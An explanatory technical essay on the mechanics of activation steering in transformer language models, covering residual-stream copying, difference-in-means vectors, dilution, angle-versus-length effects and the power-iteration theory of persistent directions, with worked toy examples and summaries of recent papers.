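# Why activation steering works: theories of persistent directions in network activations

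## Activation steering and the question of persistent directions

Activation steering changes how a neural network behaves without retraining it. While the network runs, a fixed vector (a list of numbers) is added to its internal state at a chosen layer. This can make a language model refuse requests it would have answered, or take on a different persona. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) list refusal, personality, factuality and uncertainty among the things researchers have controlled this way, but say it is still unclear precisely why steering works.

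Activation steering often adds a vector near the middle of the network, and a dozen or more layers then transform the state before the model produces a word. Those layers were trained on ordinary text without steering vectors, yet some effect of the vector must survive them in a form that still influences the output. A natural explanation is that certain directions "persist" through the layers. However, "persist" can mean several quite different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

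### The transformer and its residual stream

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer consists of attention followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention mixes information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted combination of vectors from the text up to that point. The MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. Before each of these two parts, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. As a result, attention and the MLP respond to the vector's direction and hardly at all to its length.

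Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write the update in two steps. With h(l) for a token's vector at layer l, they are:

h′ = h(l) + Attention(Norm(h(l)))

h(l+1) = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

For most purposes, one can combine both steps into a single function F, which gives h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)), where the vector h(l) is the token's activation at layer l. This short form omits that F also depends on the other tokens' vectors, because of attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, a much-studied open model, h(l) contains 4,096 numbers.

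Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Information added to the stream therefore stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The paper also reports hints that such deletion happens. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they respond to a component of the stream by adding its negative.

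After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row and the final vector (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### Computing and adding a steering vector

A standard way to compute a steering vector is to take the difference in means. The researcher collects examples that show a trait and examples that lack it, records each example's activation at one layer, often at the last token, and subtracts the mean activation of the examples without the trait from the mean activation of those with it.

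This example uses invented activations of three numbers each to steer a model toward formality. Two formal texts give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), with mean (4, 1, 1). Two casual texts give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), with mean (1, 2, 0). The steering vector is the formal mean minus the casual mean, v = (3, −1, 1). When the model runs on a new prompt, the operator replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If h = (0, 2, 1) and α = 0.5, the steered activation is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5).

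Suppose that no layers remain, that there is no final normalization, and that the vocabulary has three tokens: "Greetings" with row (1, 0, 0), "Hey" with row (0, 1, 0) and "Monday" with row (0, 0, 1). Before steering, the scores are 0, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 9%, 67% and 24%. After steering, all three scores are 1.5, so each token has a probability of 33%. Steering was meant to make "Greetings" more likely relative to "Hey", and it did. It also made "Monday" more likely, but only because one of the two formal texts happened to have a 2 in its third coordinate.

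### The linear algebra

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for opposite ones. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to a share of only 9%.

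An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix rescales without turning, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The difference between the two largest eigenvalues, here 2, is the spectral gap. Multiplying (1, 0) repeatedly by A gives (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13), and the cosine with (1, 1) rises from 0.71 to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. It rises quickly because each multiplication shrinks the component along (1, −1) threefold relative to the component along (1, 1). With eigenvalues of 3 and 2.9, it would rise far more slowly. This procedure, with a rescaling after each step, is called power iteration. Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, argue that transformer layers do something similar.

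A matrix's top input singular vector is the direction it stretches most, but the matrix may also turn that direction. The matrix B with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) sends (1, 0) to (0, 3) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), so its singular values are 3 and 1. Its top input singular vector is (1, 0), and its top output singular vector is (0, 1). B therefore amplifies (1, 0) more than any other direction, but the output has no component along (1, 0). The directions of greatest stretch coincide with the eigenvectors for A but not for B, and this is largely why theories of steering that start from eigenvectors differ from those that start from singular vectors.

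Both notions are defined for matrices, and a transformer layer is not a matrix, so they are usually applied to the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change at one layer changes the activation at a later one. Suppose a toy layer receives (x, y) and adds (0, x²) to it. At the point (1, 0), its Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). This is the identity matrix, which comes from keeping the input, plus a 2 in the lower left corner, which comes from the added x² term. For a small input change of (0.1, 0), the Jacobian predicts an output change of (0.1, 0.2), close to the true change of (0.1, 0.21). For a larger input change of (2, 0), it predicts (2, 4), but the true change is (2, 8).

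Steering vectors make sizable changes to activations. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared writing-style vectors produced manually with ones predicted by a network, and both kinds had between 18% and 36% of the length of the activations they were added to. An argument from the Jacobian, which describes the effect of small changes, therefore needs to be checked at the strength people use. It also needs to be checked on more than one input, since the entry that was 2 in the toy layer's Jacobian is 6 at (3, 0).

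### How large a cosine is large

In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between them is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean absolute value is about √(2/(πd)). Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, use this value as the baseline for unstructured directions. It is about 0.012 for d = 4,096 and 0.05 for d = 256, the width of their small test networks. A cosine of 0.1 in a Llama-sized model is therefore eight times the chance level, even though only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

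The random-direction baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, which is not true in a trained network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examined the vectors that single layers add to the residual stream of a Llama model and found them clustered around roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between adjacent layers' contributions on different tokens, which should be largely unrelated, had a standard deviation of 0.033, compared with 0.016 for random directions. The mean absolute cosine for unrelated contributions is therefore closer to 0.026 than 0.012, so when comparing real activations, it is better to measure the baseline on mismatched tokens than to take it from the formula.

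A low cosine can also mislead, because two vectors can point in unrelated directions and still have similar effects. In the writing-style experiment, the manual and predicted vectors had average cosines between −0.03 and −0.05 in 2,560 dimensions. These are slightly larger in magnitude than the chance level of 0.016, but far too small to indicate a shared direction. The two sets still reached comparable accuracy on style.

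### Four claims that share a name

"The direction persists" may mean that the added vector, αv, survives in later layers. The displacement at a layer is the steered activation minus the unsteered one. It equals αv at the layer where the vector is added, and the vector persists to the extent that the displacement at later layers still points along v. This is a claim about an intervention, so testing it requires running the model twice, once with steering and once without.

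"Persistent direction" may also mean that a concept keeps the same direction across layers. For example, a researcher might compute the difference in means for formality at layers 10 and 20, without adding anything to the network, and find two similar vectors. This comparison assumes that coordinates mean the same thing at both layers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that vectors from different points in a network need an explicit map between them before anyone compares them, even if they have the same number of entries. This is less of a problem within the residual stream, because the additive path carries coordinates unchanged from one layer to the next. It is a serious problem for vectors inside the attention mechanism, where changing the coordinates freely can change the cosines without affecting what the model computes.

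*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a displacement survives to later layers is a separate question from whether a concept keeps the same direction there. The researchers trained one steering vector for each layer of a language model to improve its mathematical reasoning, then followed the displacement that an early vector caused. At later layers, the displacements on different tokens still clustered around a common direction, but they were nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer. A displacement can therefore stay consistent across tokens without turning into the later layer's own direction. Conversely, if every layer computed its formality direction afresh from the text, the directions could match at all depths even if some layer cancelled any displacement added by steering.

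People also call a direction persistent when it dominates the activations themselves. If the activations of all tokens in a text are the rows of a matrix, its top singular value may be much larger than the others. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced this to a single token, usually the marker at the beginning of the sequence, whose vector becomes at least a thousand times longer in the middle layers. They proved that the square of the top singular value is at least M + aR, where M is the squared length of that token's vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors, and a, between 0 and 1, measures how closely those vectors align with it. With one vector of length 1,000 and 99 vectors of length 1, M alone is 99.99% of M + R.

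In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this giant vector in the model Qwen3-4B hardly changes across layers once it has formed, and hardly varies between inputs. It is about as persistent as anything in a transformer, but it holds almost no information about the input text. A dominant direction in the activations is therefore not evidence that it represents a concept, or that a vector added elsewhere will persist.

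Finally, the claim may be about the weights. Jeong and colleagues define geometric continuity as the average absolute cosine between the top singular vectors of adjacent layers' weight matrices, so it depends on the trained network and not on the input. If two adjacent layers both use the earlier matrix B, so that F(h) = Bh, their continuity is exactly 1. Yet the first layer turns a displacement of (1, 0) into (1, 0) + (0, 3) = (1, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the original. Conversely, if F contributes very little at each layer, a displacement passes through almost unchanged whatever the singular vectors are. Jeong and colleagues also distinguish continuity from signal-flow alignment, the match between one layer's top output direction and the next layer's top input direction, which is zero in the example with B.

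None of the four claims implies another without an extra premise, such as that F is small, that the top singular value is much larger than the rest, or that the input and output directions coincide. That premise then needs evidence.

### What a theory of steering has to show

To justify activation steering, a theory has to show that the displacement survives the later layers, reaches the output, and changes the intended behaviour and little else. Showing that displacements survive perfectly would not be enough to explain steering.

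A displacement can survive through the later layers and still have little or no effect on the output. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a displacement that raises every token's score equally changes no probabilities, and the final normalization removes most of any change in length. A displacement can also affect the output without keeping its direction, because a later MLP may respond to it by adding a new component that produces the effect.

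Steering breaks down most visibly at the last link. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how far steering vectors shifted a model's preference between an answer that showed a behaviour and one that did not. The average shift across their datasets was in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of individual samples shifted the opposite way, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. A failure of the vector to persist can hardly explain those samples, since the output did move.

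One reason is the "Monday" problem from the toy example. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) point out in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that a model may well represent a concept as a clean direction, while the direction a researcher recovers from limited examples is contaminated with other features that happened to vary with the concept. A theory of persistence would not fix this, and if anything, better persistence would carry the contamination through more faithfully.

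### The linear representation hypothesis

Papers on steering most often justify it with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network encodes many concepts as directions in its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), for example, bases its case for steering on the claim that approximate linear structure is "sufficiently stable and widespread to support reliable intervention". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false because, for instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Most authors rely on the weak version, but Lee and colleagues complain that it is close to irrefutable, because any counterexample can be classed as a feature that is not a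 direction.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the most careful statement of the hypothesis. Let λ be the final activation and γ(y) the unembedding row of token y, so that the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), and adding c times a vector u to λ changes them by c times u·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Suppose u has a positive dot product with every female-minus-male difference, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), and a dot product of zero with every French-minus-English difference, such as γ(roi) − γ(king). Adding u with a positive c then makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

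Park and colleagues prove that the direction separating contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" has these properties, provided that each such pair differs only in the target concept and that all such pairs differ along one shared direction. This establishes two links of the chain, that the vector affects the output and that it changes the intended concept but no other concept that can vary independently.

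But as Lee and colleagues stress, it does so only for the activation immediately before the unembedding, where no layers remain that could alter the direction. In practice, people steer at earlier layers. One study in their survey covered six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, and found that steering worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem why linear structure should show up most clearly in the middle of the network when the proofs concern the end.

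A concept can also be present in an activation without the network using it there. The standard evidence for linear representation is a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use it.

Yao and colleagues point out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object. If both are (1, 1) and we describe the same model in new coordinates that double the first entry of every activation, the steering vector becomes (2, 1), but the probe must become (0.5, 1) to keep its predictions the same. Their cosine drops from 1 to 0.8, although the model hasn't changed.

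Where the hypothesis holds, it gives a reason to expect a usable direction for a concept at layer 15. It doesn't explain what layers 16 to 28 do to a vector added along that direction. The obvious place to start looking for an explanation is the addition in the layer update.

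## How the residual connection carries an added vector

Suppose an operator adds αv at layer l and changes nothing else. Since later layers only add to the residual stream, αv stays in the sum to the end. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the activation after the last layer, L, as

h(L) = h(l) + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers output while the model runs with steering. Those layers also produce output without steering, so R(0) is not zero, and the displacement at the end is αv + R(α) − R(0).

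This equation is exact at every strength, and it gives the simplest explanation of why steering works, which is that the residual connection copies the vector to the output. But the equation doesn't limit R(α) − R(0). If the later layers respond to αv by writing −αv, the displacement is zero and the equation still holds. So how much the copying explains depends on what the later layers write in response.

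### Direct and indirect paths

For a small α, the Jacobian gives that response. Each later layer keeps the displacement it receives and adds J times that displacement, where J is the Jacobian of the layer's own output F. In other words, the layer multiplies the displacement by I + J, where I is the identity matrix. With two later layers, αv becomes

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)αv = αv + J₁αv + J₂αv + J₂J₁αv

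The term αv on the right is the direct path, which carries the vector to the output unchanged. The other terms, which make up the indirect path, are the first layer's response to the vector, the second layer's response to the vector, and the second layer's response to what the first layer added. With sixteen later layers, there are 65,536 terms, and only αv is direct. *The Depth of Deception Steering* (Gupta, 2026) groups the indirect terms into one matrix M, so the final displacement is α(I + M)v.

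Suppose αv = (1, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 0.5), making the displacement (1, 0.5). If the second layer then removes 60% of the first coordinate and doubles the second, the displacement becomes (0.4, 1), and its cosine with v is only 0.37. The direct path still carries αv in full, but the second layer has also added −0.6αv. One term in the expansion is therefore the unchanged αv, though the total displacement may point in a quite different direction.

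*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues against citing the additive structure as a reason to expect steering to work. Adding v changes the input of every later layer, and those layers respond nonlinearly, so one can't predict the final activation by simply adding v to the original. The note adds that one can write an activation in any network, even one without residual connections, as a weighted sum of layer outputs by giving the most recent layer a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

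This is right about prediction, and one could say something similar about the direct path, since any matrix equals I + M for some M. But the two kinds of network differ when a layer's computation doesn't respond to v. In a residual network, J maps v to zero and v passes through unchanged. Without the residual connection, the layer's output replaces its input, so v is lost. The residual architecture therefore preserves v by default, although training can cause later layers to override this. The note suggests that residual connections make functions that exploit the additive flow easier to learn, which is an argument about training as well as architecture.

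*Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) offers some evidence for the default. Jiang and colleagues compared layers of a vision transformer using cosine similarity and a second measure that ignores rotations. If layers rotated the representation, the cosine would fall while the other measure stayed high. The two followed the same trend, so there was little rotation, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the residual connections. However, activations from distant layers were almost perpendicular. The later layers had kept the coordinates but added a lot of new material, and an added vector has to compete with that material too.

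### Why a large enough vector always persists

Attention and the MLP are continuous functions of normalized inputs, so the output of each has a maximum length, however long the activation becomes. R(α) is a sum of finitely many such outputs, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that its length stays below a fixed bound as α grows. The length of αv grows without limit, so the direction of the final activation approaches that of v.

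As an invented example, if h(l) has length 50 and each of 16 later layers can add a vector of length at most 10, then everything in h(L) apart from αv has length at most 210. If αv has length 2,100, the final activation lies within 6 degrees of v, whatever the layers add. A length of 15, or 30% of h(l), is closer to ordinary practice. The later layers can then add more than ten times the length of αv, so the bound no longer limits the angle between the final activation and v.

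The final normalization removes the length, so at very large α the token scores approach those that v would produce alone, and the prompt stops affecting them. The proof requires only that v is not zero and, with LayerNorm (which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates), that its entries are not all equal. A random vector meets these conditions, and so does the formality vector that also promoted "Monday". Near-perfect persistence at high strength therefore results from the architecture and is not evidence that v represents anything.

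The model's output shows whether v means anything. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered with α = 200 and listed the most probable next tokens. For a joy vector these included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and for an evil vector "horrifying" and "murderous". Steering at middle and late layers produced words more closely related to the concept than steering at early layers did. The guarantee that v persists is the same at every layer, so it can't explain that difference.

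### What happens at intermediate strengths

Most of the theorems in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* concern a simplified model with no later layers and no normalization. The model assigns each context a freely chosen vector, and a matrix turns that vector into token scores. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, steering with a difference in means multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here α is the steering strength, and M measures how much more likely the token is after contexts with the concept than after contexts without it.

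Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 1%, 4% and 95%, and M values of 2, 1 and 0. At α = 2, the second token has risen to 16.5%. At α = 6, it has fallen to 1%, because the first token has reached 99%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rise and fall is the general pattern. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. The concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve. When α is near zero, the model's average prediction error on its training data grows with α², because a perfectly trained model starts at the minimum of that error and a small step away from a minimum raises the error very little.

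They then tested these predictions on eleven language models, steering toward twelve concepts. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. The frequency of the concept in generated text mostly followed an S-curve, except where punctuation became the most probable token and the output degenerated. On a million tokens of web text, the error was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large α, as expected once the prompt no longer affects the output.

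I don't think we can conclude that R hardly matters just because a theory without it predicts so much. The rise and fall appears whenever token scores change in proportion to α, which they do whether the final displacement is αv or α(I + M)v, with Gupta's M. A model in which the whole effect came through the indirect path could produce the same curves.

### Dilution

At the strengths people use, v shares the stream with everything the layers add, and the stream vector gets longer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes this growth as well known in transformers that normalize the input of each block. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the length grows whenever a layer's output points partly along the current stream. In its experiments, the stream vectors in standard models reached up to 120 times the length of those in a design built to prevent the growth.

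A vector of fixed length therefore makes up a shrinking share of the stream. Suppose h(l) has length 100, v has length 30 and is perpendicular to it, and the rest of the stream grows by 5% per layer. At layer l, v is 30% as long as the rest and turns the activation by about 17 degrees. Sixteen layers later, the rest has length 218, so v is only 14% as long and turns the activation by about 8 degrees, even though no layer has deleted any part of v. The angle matters because the next block depends on the stream's direction far more than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. A 17-degree turn at the later layer would require a vector of length 65, so a strength tuned at one layer doesn't carry over to another.

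The example covers only the direct path. Later layers may also amplify v, and as the stream grows, each layer has more difficulty changing its direction. We therefore can't predict the strength of the final effect from dilution alone.

Some newer designs change the residual path. *LayerRoPE* lists Attention Residuals, which replace the plain sum with a learned combination of streams from different depths, and Hyper-Connections, which split the stream into several parallel ones. In these models, v may reach later layers with a coefficient other than 1, so the argument that the residual connection copies v forward unchanged would need a new derivation.

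### What adding a vector does to angle and length

Adding a vector v changes both the direction of an activation and its length. Let r be the length of the activation, c its cosine with v, and a the length of v. The new length is √(r² + 2arc + a²), and the new cosine is (rc + a) divided by that length. With r = 100, c = 0 and a = 30, the length becomes 104 and the cosine 0.29. If r is 50 instead, the same vector gives a cosine of 0.51. A single steering strength therefore turns the activations of some tokens much further than those of others.

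Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length stayed near chance.

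Aparin and Gaintseva then compared two ways of turning each activation to the same angle with v, at a layer three quarters of the way through the network. The first adds enough of v to reach the angle, which lets the activation's length grow. The second rotates the activation and keeps its length fixed. At large angles, rotation damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text and its accuracy on a general knowledge test much more than addition did. When they rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7, also lengthening them by 20% reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

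They suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept. The unrolled equation also allows a more mechanical explanation. Lengthening every activation without changing its direction leaves the next block's normalized input, and therefore its output, unchanged. The block then adds this output to a longer vector, which changes that vector's direction less. Length would then control how far later layers can revise the steered state. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one layer per model and four length settings.

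Keeping an activation's length fixed isn't always harmful. When researchers added the same vector to every token's activation and then rescaled each activation to its original length, the model behaved much as it did under plain addition.

### Subtracting the vector at a later layer

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether the steering effect still depends on the added vector after later layers have responded to it. They used function vectors, which they built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They added the vector at an early layer, let some layers run, and then subtracted the same vector. The subtraction removes αv from the sum but leaves everything the layers in between wrote in response to it. If those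 layers had already used the vector to write their own representation of the task, the steering effect should remain.

The test covered fourteen vectors, seven in Qwen2.5-7B and seven in Llama-3.1-8B, across four word tasks. In every case, the task-specific effect vanished unless the subtraction came late. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at blocks 22–24 of 28 in Qwen and 18–25 of 32 in Llama. Comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer by those depths, so even this late survival is not clear evidence of a task-specific representation.

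This is the best evidence here that the copied vector matters. It counts against the idea that the first few layers convert the vector into something else, after which the vector itself has no effect. But it doesn't show that the vector acts on the output directly, since blocks in the second half of the network may read it. Shih and colleagues likewise say that the test establishes continued dependence on the displacement "without identifying how later layers use it".

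The subtraction can also overshoot. In the earlier toy example, the displacement after two layers was (0.4, 1). Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (−0.6, 1), which has a negative component along v because the second layer had already erased part of v. An effect could therefore vanish even though the layers in between had written something useful.

Shih and colleagues ran a more direct check by adding the vector after the final block, where only the direct path remains. The effect was close to zero in both models. Taken at face value, this means that later layers have to process the vector for it to have much effect. However, they call the set of comparisons that includes this one inconclusive, because a numerical check on one control vector narrowly failed.

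They also compared vectors of equal length, on one task per model. They scored each vector by dividing the gain it produced by the gain from replacing the activation at every remaining layer with the activation from a prompt with correct examples. In Llama, the task's own vector scored 0.82 and four others scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.54, but three of the others scored between 0.61 and 0.67. The residual connection copies all these vectors equally faithfully, so copying can't explain why Llama responded to only one of them.

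### Removing the direct effect on chosen tokens

Gupta proposes another way to separate the paths. The method uses a set of tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as "lie", "trick" and "honest", and removes from v every component that would directly change their scores. For small changes, any effect the remaining vector has on those tokens must come through later layers. The method cannot cover the whole vocabulary, because the unembedding rows of a typical model span the entire space and nothing of v would be left. The paper gives the mathematics and the predictions but reports no results for deception.

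Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on tool choice in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. A tool is an outside function, such as a weather lookup, that the model can call by name. They steered models from one tool to another, using the difference in means between requests for the two tools as the steering vector. They then removed the vector's components along directions built from the unembedding rows of all fifteen tool names. In the middle layers where steering had the largest advantage over raising the target name's score, 92% to 100% of the successful switches remained. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched.

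The direct path therefore accounts for nearly all of steering's effect at the last layer and very little of it in the middle, at least for tool names in the three models tested. Steering at the last layer was nevertheless more effective than steering in the middle at the strength Wu and colleagues used. Sinii and colleagues found a similar divide in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering at most of the earlier layers shifted the final activation in similar directions, while steering at the last layer shifted it in a different one.

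Two other studies found effective vectors with no obvious direct effect. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) applied the unembedding to function vectors for twelve tasks in six models. Even vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy gave incoherent lists of tokens. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied a vector that makes a reasoning model backtrack. The version from layer 10 worked without pointing toward the words that signal backtracking. Versions from later layers pointed toward those words but steered less well.

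*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that a steering vector must give the target token a high score when the unembedding is applied to it, and reports that a measure based on this readout predicts which layer to steer at, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. But the correlation doesn't establish that the direct path causes the effect. Later layers may also respond to a vector that reads out as the right word, and Wu and colleagues' vectors still worked in the middle layers after the readable part was gone.

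## The eigenvector argument: layers as steps of power iteration

The residual connection keeps later layers from overwriting an added vector, but it doesn't determine what those layers write in response. Li and Altafini propose that each layer turns every token a little toward the top eigenvector of a matrix built from the layer's attention weights. If this effect were strong in a real network, one direction in the residual stream would grow at the expense of all others, making it the natural candidate for a persistent direction.

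### From a layer to a matrix

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes its own weighted average of the tokens' vectors and multiplies it by its own value matrix. An output matrix then combines the heads' results into one vector.

Li and Altafini leave out the MLP. If all heads attend in the same way, the rest of the layer is

x′ = Norm(x + ηFm)

where x is the token's vector, m is the average that attention computes, and Norm rescales the result to length 1. The layer matrix F is the product of the output matrix and the stacked value matrices of all the heads. The number η sets the size of the attention update relative to the residual connection.

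Here F multiplies the average m, but in power iteration it would multiply the token's own vector x. Once all tokens have the same vector, m equals x and the update becomes Norm((I + ηF)x). This is one step of power iteration with the matrix I + ηF, which has the same eigenvectors as F, but with each eigenvalue λ replaced by 1 + ηλ.

The argument therefore needs a reason for the tokens to become equal. If attention is uniform, it adds the same vector ηFm to every token. The differences between tokens stay the same, but the tokens usually get longer, so rescaling them to length 1 shrinks the differences. Take two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), let η = 1, and let F be the earlier matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose top eigenvector is (1, 1). The tokens' average m is (0.5, 0.5), and F sends it to (1.5, 1.5). Adding this to each token gives (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) before rescaling. The cosine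 between the tokens rises from 0 to 0.88, and the cosine of each with (1, 1) rises from 0.71 to 0.97. After another layer, these cosines are 0.992 and 0.998.

F has largest eigenvalue λ₁, with eigenvector v₁. When the tokens are already close to v₁, their differences shrink by a factor of 1/(1 + ηλ₁) per layer. A component that all tokens share along another eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ, shrinks by a factor of (1 + ηλ)/(1 + ηλ₁). If λ is close to λ₁, the second factor is close to 1, so the tokens can merge within a few layers but take many more to turn toward v₁.

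### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Li and Altafini covers a network without MLPs in which all layers have the same weights and every token attends to every other. F must be symmetric, which makes its eigenvalues real and its eigenvectors perpendicular, and λ₁ must be positive and strictly larger than the other eigenvalues. If all the tokens then start close enough to v₁, they converge to it as the number of layers goes to infinity. The same is true of −v₁. The theorem doesn't specify how close the tokens must start or how many layers they need.

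The theorem also limits η when the most negative eigenvalue is larger in size than λ₁. Suppose F has eigenvalues 2 and −2.5. Repeated multiplication by F alone would make the second direction dominate, because 2.5 is larger than 2. With the residual connection and η = 1, the factors are 3 and −1.5, so the first direction dominates. At η = 5 they are 11 and −11.5, and the second dominates again. The theorem excludes this case by requiring η to be less than 2 divided by the size of the sum of the two eigenvalues. In this example, η must be less than 4. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026), a follow-up, singles out this preference for the most positive eigenvalue over the largest in absolute value as a notable result.

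The follow-up also proves a stronger result for a simpler model in which attention is fixed at uniform. If η is small enough, tokens converge to v₁ or −v₁ from almost every starting point. This requires, among other things, that η be less than 1 divided by twice the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. For ALBERT-base, a real model discussed below, this limit is about 0.13, while the simulations use η = 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so tokens can still converge when η is above the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. When a single head computes its attention from the tokens, Altafini found that the tokens can also settle into two groups at opposite ends of an eigenvector. Such states were rare in simulations, and a modest perturbation was enough to move the tokens out of them.

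*Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing* (2024) states the two textbook requirements for power iteration: the top eigenvalue must be strictly larger in magnitude than the next, and the starting vector must have some component along the top eigenvector. Learned matrices can violate the first in two ways. If the top eigenvalues are a complex pair, the tokens keep rotating in a plane instead of settling on a single direction. If the top two eigenvalues are real but nearly equal, the tokens quickly approach the plane of the two eigenvectors and then move very slowly within it. In both cases, Li and Altafini measure how much of each token lies in the plane.

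Theorem 1 also leaves out the attention used in GPT-type models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) reviews what mathematicians have proved for this case when all layers share a value matrix. The first token, which attends only to itself, converges for any such matrix. When the value matrix is the identity, all tokens provably converge to the first token's starting vector. The identity favours no direction, so the outcome depends on the input. For other matrices, the proposed role of the leading eigenvectors is still partly conjecture, and the paper leaves the link between those eigenvectors and meaning in real networks to future work. A theory of steering would need that link, because v₁ is a property of the weights, and nothing in the argument so far shows that it represents formality, refusal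 or any other concept.

### Rank collapse

When all tokens converge to the same vector, the matrix with those tokens as rows approaches rank 1, meaning every row is a multiple of a single vector. Researchers call this rank collapse or oversmoothing, and studied it well before anyone connected it to steering. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proved that a network made only of attention layers, with no residual connections or MLPs, collapses "doubly exponentially" with depth. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) explains that the term comes from the exponent 3ˡ in the bound for l layers. For example, if the factor is one half, raising it to the powers 3, 9 and 27 gives 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007, so three layers remove practically all differences between tokens.

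The 2021 paper also removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and the tokens collapsed rapidly in each. According to the paper, this doesn't show how trained transformers behave, because without those connections the MLPs receive inputs very unlike those in training.

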